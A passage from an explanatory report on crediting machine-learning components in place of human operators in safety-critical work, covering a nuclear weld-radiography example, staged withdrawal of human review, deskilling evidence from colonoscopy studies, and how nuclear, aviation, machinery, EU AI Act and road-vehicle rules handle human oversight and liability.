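| The software misses few enough serious defects | Misses on freshly X-rayed reference welds | Radiographers read every film |
| Films come from the operating domain | Films that are too pale or from an unknown scanner | A radiographer reads those films |
| The approved version is running | Answers to stored films | The plant suspends the software |
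| Radiographers can take over | Their own misses on reference films | The plant retrains them and stops crediting them |

The limits and responses have to be in the safety case before anyone sees the measurements. A manager who chooses a limit after a bad month, with a backlog of welds waiting, has a strong reason to choose a generous one.

An indicator within its limit is weaker evidence than the original test. Software that missed 12 per cent of defects would breach a target of 10 per cent, but it would usually stay below the indicator's limit of 16 misses in 100. The indicator is meant to reveal large changes quickly. Some claims have no useful indicator. For example, no measurement can confirm that the dutyholder identified everything the radiographer used to do, so people have to re-examine that claim at set intervals and after any surprising event.

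### Withdrawing human review in stages

The dutyholder can reduce human inspection in stages. For the weld films, ONR's advice to start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates could take the following form.

| Stage | What radiographers read | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Every film, without seeing the software's answers | The software meets its targets on new films, and someone has explained each disagreement | None, as nobody relies on the software yet |
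| Full review | Every film, with the software's answers | Radiographers correct errors planted in those answers | The software misses defects of a kind it found in tests |
| Sampling | Flagged films and some cleared ones | Indicators stay within limits, and another inspection would reveal misses | An indicator crosses its limit, or the model or scanner changes |
| No review of cleared films | Flagged films only | Not applicable | As for sampling, or someone later finds a serious defect that the software cleared |

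Silent running gives the best evidence, because the radiographers' answers are independent of the software's. To show 90 per cent detection with two misses allowed, the dutyholder needs 61 defects. With defects in 2 per cent of films, that takes about 3,050 films, or seven months at this plant. The plant must also check some welds by ultrasound or by cutting them open, because the radiographers and the software can agree and both be wrong.

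The Mayo Clinic follows a similar order. It first runs a limited release to check whether the right images reach the algorithm and whether the computers can handle the load. Volunteer radiologists then try the algorithm in their normal work, and the hospital usually releases it for general use at one site before extending it to others.

Agreement between radiographers and the software is weaker evidence during full review, because radiographers who have seen the software's answer may simply accept it, as the mammography experiment described earlier suggests. Deliberately adding errors to the software's answers measures how often this happens, as long as someone corrects the errors before the welds go into service.

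*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance to decide when software should move back to an earlier stage. In a check of 100 reference welds, for example, 16 misses could trigger an investigation and 20 could suspend the software. Software that still missed 10 per cent of defects would reach 20 misses in about one check in 500, while software whose miss rate had risen to 20 per cent would reach it in more than half of checks. A retrained model should normally return to silent running. When a new scanner is introduced, only its films need to return to that stage.

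The final stage, ending sampling, is the hardest to justify. Requiring a long sample with no missed defects would be a mistake, because software performing exactly as approved has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,400 films without missing one. Ending sampling also saves little, since a radiographer who reads one cleared film in 20 has about 230 extra films a year. Those films are the plant's only chance to discover a kind of failure that nobody thought to include in the reference set. Unless another inspection covers every weld, most dutyholders should probably keep sampling.

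### Whether people can still take over

Moving back a stage works only if the radiographers can still do the job. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using detection software in late 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

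Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software concentrate less when it is off. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have had less time for each patient, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably still affect the result after statistical adjustment.

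A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
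|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

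Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the evidence for loss of skill as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. However, neither study tested a full substitution. The doctors still examined every patient themselves, whereas a radiographer at the sampling stage stops reading most films. The Norwegian result therefore gives little reassurance that staff would keep their skills under full substitution, and a dutyholder should measure the skills of its own staff.

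In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent with the software on and 22.4 per cent with it off. The later figures alone suggest that the software helped, but if the fall from 28.4 per cent was real, doctors who already use the software are a poor benchmark for judging it. A dutyholder should measure how well its radiographers perform before they first see the software's answers.

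Reading only the difficult films may change people's judgement too. At the invented plant, about 2 per cent of all films show a serious defect, compared with 27 per cent of the flagged films. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see normal images will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it. They suggest mixing some normal images into everyone's work. The random sample of cleared films already does this for radiographers, and the plant can add reference films with known defects to measure how many of those defects the radiographers find.

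Without such measurements, suspending the software could make the plant less safe. Suppose radiographers missed 5 per cent of defects when they read every film, but would miss 25 per cent after several years without practice. Handing the films back to them because the software's miss rate had risen to 20 per cent would let more defects through.

The plant also needs enough radiographers to read every film if it suspends the software. For every 1,000 films, they normally read the 67 that the software flags and perhaps 93 of those it clears. Without the software, they would have to read all 1,000, over six times as many. At the Mayo Clinic, when one algorithm failed to produce an outline of the arteries, specialists had to draw it from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

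ONR expects safety cases to cover the effect of AI on skills, particularly where people must step in if the system is unavailable. A plant that cannot keep its radiographers in practice may still be able to fall back safely by leaving new welds out of service until someone competent has read the films. This takes time and money but lets no extra defects through. The pump operator cannot wait in this way, so if the dutyholder credits a person with starting the standby pump when the component fails, that person has to practise on a simulator for as long as the credit lasts.

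## What regulators and standards accept

A dutyholder may have good evidence for replacing a human operator with a machine-learning component and still lack permission to do it. Some rules leave it to the applicant to make the safety argument, while others require a particular kind of person to be present. Many of these rules were written before anyone proposed crediting a learned component.

| Field, December 2026 | What a learned component may do | What remains unsettled |
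|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | Carry any safety claim that the dutyholder can justify | How much evidence is enough |
| US power reactors | Assist, at older plants, where a licensed operator must be at the controls | Whether it can count as a safety feature in a new design |
| European aviation | Assist a crew or share its tasks, under proposed guidance | Acting when nobody can override it |
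| Machinery in the EU | Perform a safety function, often after an independent assessment | Which tests show that it is safe |
| British roads | Drive an authorised vehicle, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | How to compare it with a careful driver |

### Nuclear sites in Britain

British nuclear law has no separate test for AI. ONR (2024) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, and asks for more explanation as the safety claim grows. If conventional equipment can control the risk by itself, the dutyholder only has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm, but has to explain much more about how the AI works and how it can fail if it performs a critical function.

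This freedom has led to little use of AI so far. In April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain used AI for a critical safety or security function. Two years later, ONR still knew of only limited operational use anywhere, particularly for functions related to safety. It reported that research had not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it saw signs that a well-designed surrounding system could make some applications safe enough. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project that built a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time.

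The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and approval by one regulator does not bind the others. They sort AI systems by how independently they act and how much harm their failure could do. For systems that could do significant harm, the regulators want a robust check of every output if people can check it before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

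The weld proposal is hard to classify under this scheme because a radiographer would have time to check every film but would not read most of them. A dutyholder should therefore classify the software by the checks people will make, and treat it as a system whose outputs go unchecked.

The joint principles also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this would rule out the weld proposal's target of 90 per cent detection, even though a test on representative welds can support that target. The statement is more reasonable for emergencies that developers can only simulate.

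#### A timetable for acceptance

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, proposes starting with simple, less critical systems and establishing assurance methods for components with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It rates a component's risk partly by whether conventional monitors or people would easily notice its failures. If a component might significantly affect a safety function, its risk is medium when its failures are easy to detect and high when they are not.

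This puts the weld reader higher than its slow, routine task might suggest, because when it clears a cracked weld, its answer looks exactly like a correct one. If a pump component starts the wrong pump, by contrast, a working flow sensor will soon show that flow is missing.

Adelard divides the work into three overlapping phases. The first takes one or two years and identifies the gaps in current methods. In the second, within about five years, regulators accept the first learned components for functions that need only low reliability. The third, within three to ten years, covers critical uses such as control-room systems. In March 2026 Adelard judged the industry to be still early in the first phase, so on this schedule the first uses that need only low reliability would come by about 2031 and control-room uses by about 2036. These are planning figures, and Adelard expects the pace to depend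 on how much the industry wants the technology. It suggests that regulators might still refuse full autonomy in critical uses without effective human supervision.

### American reactors that need no credited operator

The United States has taken a different route, designing plants that don't need credited operator action. A new set of licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires that such a plant meet its safety criteria without relying on human action, and that credible human errors cannot disable its safety features.

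The invented pump plant would not qualify, because without its operator the accident frequency would be 100 in a million a year, against a limit of ten. If the automatic shutdown system failed only once in 20,000 demands instead of once in 1,000, the frequency without any operator would be

0.1 × 1 × 0.00005 = 0.000005 a year,

or five in a million. The dutyholder would then have no operator credit to transfer, and could use a learned component to start the pump without relying on it for safety.

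Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that "generally licensed" operators at these plants replace the individually licensed ones required elsewhere. The section that defines this class of plants requires safety features to be protected from human errors but does not mention machine learning, so an applicant who installed a learned controller would have to cover its errors elsewhere in the safety analysis.

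Another proposal, Part 57, would let applicants for very small reactors include features for remote or autonomous operation, according to the NRC's summary. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. If one cause made several reactors need help at once, that operator would face the same difficulty as the specialist who covers 20 plants. A presidential order required the final rule by 23 November 2026 (NRC, 2026). The first major reactor rule completed under that order, in late October, was a different one, about reusing test data from government projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

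An autonomous reactor does not necessarily use machine learning. A small reactor with strong natural safety features could run on conventional control software. In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, which was a first for the United States according to Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. The test demonstrated a technique on a university reactor, and no regulator credited a learned component with a safety function based on it.

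### Aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI by how much authority the human user keeps. Its 2024 guidance has three levels, each in two parts:

- At level 1, the system supports a person, either by presenting information (1A) or by helping with a decision (1B).
- At level 2, the system and the person work as a team. The system may carry out tasks under the person's direction (2A) or share a goal and adapt to the person (2B).
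- At level 3, the system decides and acts by itself. At 3A a person can step in when alerted, and at 3B nobody can.

The levels describe how much authority a system has, rather than how much of the safety claim rests on it. A level 1 system that tells a pilot which runway is clear may support much of that claim if the pilot has no other way to find out. The same may be true of the Sellafield software and sludge. EASA therefore also considers how serious a failure would be. In its 2024 guidance, EASA anticipated that applicants could not yet use learned items at the two most demanding levels of development assurance, which apply where a fault could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure.

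In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments open until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal covers models trained on data at levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. A learned component could therefore take over a defined task from a pilot who can still override it. Separate rules still require two pilots, and EASA's study of flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise gave it no reason to relax that requirement.

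### Functional safety standards and machinery

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, the lowest level corresponds to a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01, and the highest to one between 0.0001 and 0.00001. The pump operator's failure probability of 0.05 would fall in the lowest band, so a component replacing the operator would not have to meet the standard's most demanding levels.

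The 2010 edition hardly mentions AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults but does not recommend it above the lowest level, so an engineer who uses it at a higher level has to justify the choice. The entry does not cover components that read welds or diagnose pump faults.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, divides AI technology into three groups. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards, the second needs additional methods, and the third has no known adequate methods. The report also classifies AI by how the system uses it. A component that makes automatic safety decisions needs more assurance than one that engineers use during design, or one that other equipment prevents from affecting safety. A fixed weld reader would probably belong in the second group of technologies and the most demanding class of use.

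ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements, but it was still in development in 2025. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that neither document includes safety cases, although the automotive standards do. They recommend safety cases for machinery but found no detailed published example that involved AI. They also acknowledge that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak.

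#### A person detector on a saw

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer might use a camera and a learned model to stop a saw when somebody comes too close. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour counts as "self-evolving" under the regulation, and an independent assessor must examine it before sale. Wolny and colleagues interpret this category as excluding models that stay fixed after training.

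The fixed model may still need an independent assessment, because devices that detect people are on a second list of products. For products on that list, the requirement depends on whether there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a safety component of a product counts as "high-risk" only if it requires an independent assessment. A new standard could therefore take a detector out of the high-risk class even if it still misses people just as often.

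Wolny and colleagues also object that neither law explains why a product that meets all its requirements would be safe. A manufacturer could meet the requirements for data quality, record-keeping and oversight and still have a detector that fails to recognise someone kneeling. A safety case would make the manufacturer explain how meeting those requirements supports the claim that the saw stops in time.

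### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

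The Act does not generally require a person to make or confirm each decision. Its rule for remote biometric identification supports this reading. Two people normally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the Act does not set a similar rule for every high-risk system.

A dutyholder covered by the Act could therefore remove the radiographer who reads every film, but someone must still be able to oversee the software and stop it. The human's job changes from judging welds to checking that the software still judges them properly. The Act does not specify what share of films the overseer must read, and the duty scales with the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Reading a sample might be enough only for welds that another inspection also covers.

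To credit a human overseer in the safety case, the dutyholder has to show that the overseer can correct the component in time. Complying with the oversight duty in Article 14 does not show this. Giving the overseer a stop button satisfies part of that article, but if the component fails to start a pump, stopping the component leaves the plant without cooling.

As passed, the Act imposed its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 on uses that it lists directly, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2027 on safety components of regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a learned safety component in a product.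 The negotiations also reopened the question of how far the Act should apply directly to machinery, so the route that Wolny and colleagues describe may change.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU must take the oversight requirement into account when it writes the technical rules for those industries. Doing so is one purpose of EASA's proposal.

### Rules that set a goal and rules that name a person

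Britain's goal-setting nuclear law sets the ALARP test and leaves the method open, so a dutyholder may propose any combination of people, learned components and conventional equipment. The older American reactor rules are prescriptive and require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is operating, whatever the safety analysis shows. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), they also bar a plant from automatically changing its output to match demand in response to outside signals, but the newer Part 53 allows this with appropriate measures.

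Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes Part 53 as a move from prescribing designs to assessing whether a design achieves defined safety outcomes. If a prescriptive rule requires a person, an applicant cannot substitute a machine-learning component, however strong the evidence, unless the regulator grants an exemption or changes the rule. Under a goal-setting rule, the applicant can make the case immediately but cannot know beforehand what will be enough. ONR worries that dutyholders respond to that uncertainty by assuming the regulator will refuse, and so never propose something better.

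Prescriptive rules have a perhaps unintended advantage. If the law requires an operator in the control room, the plant keeps the operator's unlisted contributions, such as the manual shutdown that nobody wrote down. A goal-setting regime lets the dutyholder remove the operator on the basis of an incomplete list of what the operator does. But an operator who watches a reliable component for years may satisfy the staffing rule and still be out of practice when the component fails.

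A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a person by default but allowing an exception if the dutyholder can justify it. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wants the change, as it did for one-pilot cruise. Part 53 similarly lets an applicant use its own analysis to justify the number of licensed operators.

### Who answers when no operator decided

The seventh premise requires someone to answer for the risk that remains. Nuclear law, British road law and medical law assign that responsibility differently.

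A British nuclear licensee keeps its legal duty whatever it automates or buys. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, it must also compensate people for injury or damage from a nuclear accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot claim from its suppliers. Someone harmed by a leak would therefore not have to find out whether a radiographer, a model or a software company missed the crack that caused it. But suppliers have less reason to take care unless the licensee writes an incentive into the contract.

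The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the human driver. Each authorised vehicle will have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for driving itself. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the vehicle asks that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive.

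The regulator will be able to fine the entity or suspend its authorisation. The entity and its senior managers can also commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then claim against whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

Medicine has no equivalent scheme. In England, a doctor is normally negligent only if no responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and a hospital is liable for the negligence of its staff. If software reports a scan and no doctor looks at it, a patient could argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the software, or that the product was defective. A new EU directive, which treats software as a product, makes the defect claim easier for products that reach the market after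 9 December 2026. British law is less clear about software supplied by itself.

Neither claim works well when the software performs as approved. US regulators authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR knowing that it had missed one in eight patients with significant disease. A patient whose disease it misses may be badly harmed even though the developer concealed nothing and the clinic followed the instructions. A competent specialist can also miss disease, but the patient can ask what the specialist saw. In its 2019 policy, the American Medical Association calls on developers of autonomous diagnostic AI to accept liability for its errors and carry insurance, which would help the patient without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

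### Whether somebody must have judged the case

One moral objection to removing the operator is that nobody then answers for a wrong decision, even if the company pays compensation or a fine. A radiographer who clears a cracked weld has looked at the film, had reasons for the decision and can explain or regret it, whereas nobody has considered a weld that a component clears. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because the people who build and use them cannot predict their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it.

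Organisations already answer for automatic protection. If a reactor's automatic shutdown system fails to act, the licensee is responsible even though no person decided to keep the reactor running. British courts can also convict a company of corporate manslaughter when gross failures in how its senior managers organised the work cause a death. Few people would want to replace a fast automatic shutdown with a slower human one just so that an individual could be held responsible.

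Machine-learning components are only partly comparable to automatic protection systems. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish automation, which follows rules that people set in advance, from autonomy, which responds to situations that nobody programmed. An engineer chose the temperature above which a shutdown system acts and can defend that choice, but nobody chose which patterns of grey pixels a machine-learning component treats as harmless. The regulators note that once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and they do not settle which.

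People can still be responsible for accepting the component. At the plant with 5,000 films a year, a manager who approves the weld software knows that it will miss about ten serious defects a year, but not which ones. The manager can take responsibility for accepting that number, for the other inspections that should catch the missed defects, and for what the plant does if the number rises. This is more like the engineer's responsibility for a temperature limit than the radiographer's for one film.

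When a machine-learning component replaces a human operator, a person no longer considers each case, and how much that matters depends on the task. A plant mainly needs its welds to be sound, so it matters little whether a person inspects them. A patient might reasonably want a doctor to look at the scan, even if the doctor is slightly less accurate than the component. A hospital can respect that wish by offering a human reading, without claiming that it makes the patient safer.

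Keeping a person to take the blame can also be unjust. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A radiographer who signs 5,000 software reports a year, with a few seconds for each, would be in that position. British road law protects the person in the driver's seat from this by granting them immunity while the vehicle drives itself.

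Whoever is responsible for accepting a component must be able to assess it. ONR expects dutyholders to understand how a supplier's AI can fail and to judge whether it suits their plant, but says the necessary skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector. The loss of the Nimrod shows that a formal chain of responsibility can achieve little without that understanding. Organisations had produced, checked and accepted its safety case, but neither they nor the individuals whom Haddon-Cave's review later criticised by name had stopped the aircraft from flying with the fault.

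The dutyholder should therefore name the person who accepts the component before it goes into service, and give that person access to the test results, enough expert help to challenge them, and the authority to refuse. The plant also needs to keep each film with the software's output and the version that produced it. If a weld later leaks, investigators can find out whether the software made one of its expected errors, whether it had deteriorated, or whether someone had approved it for welds it had not been tested on.
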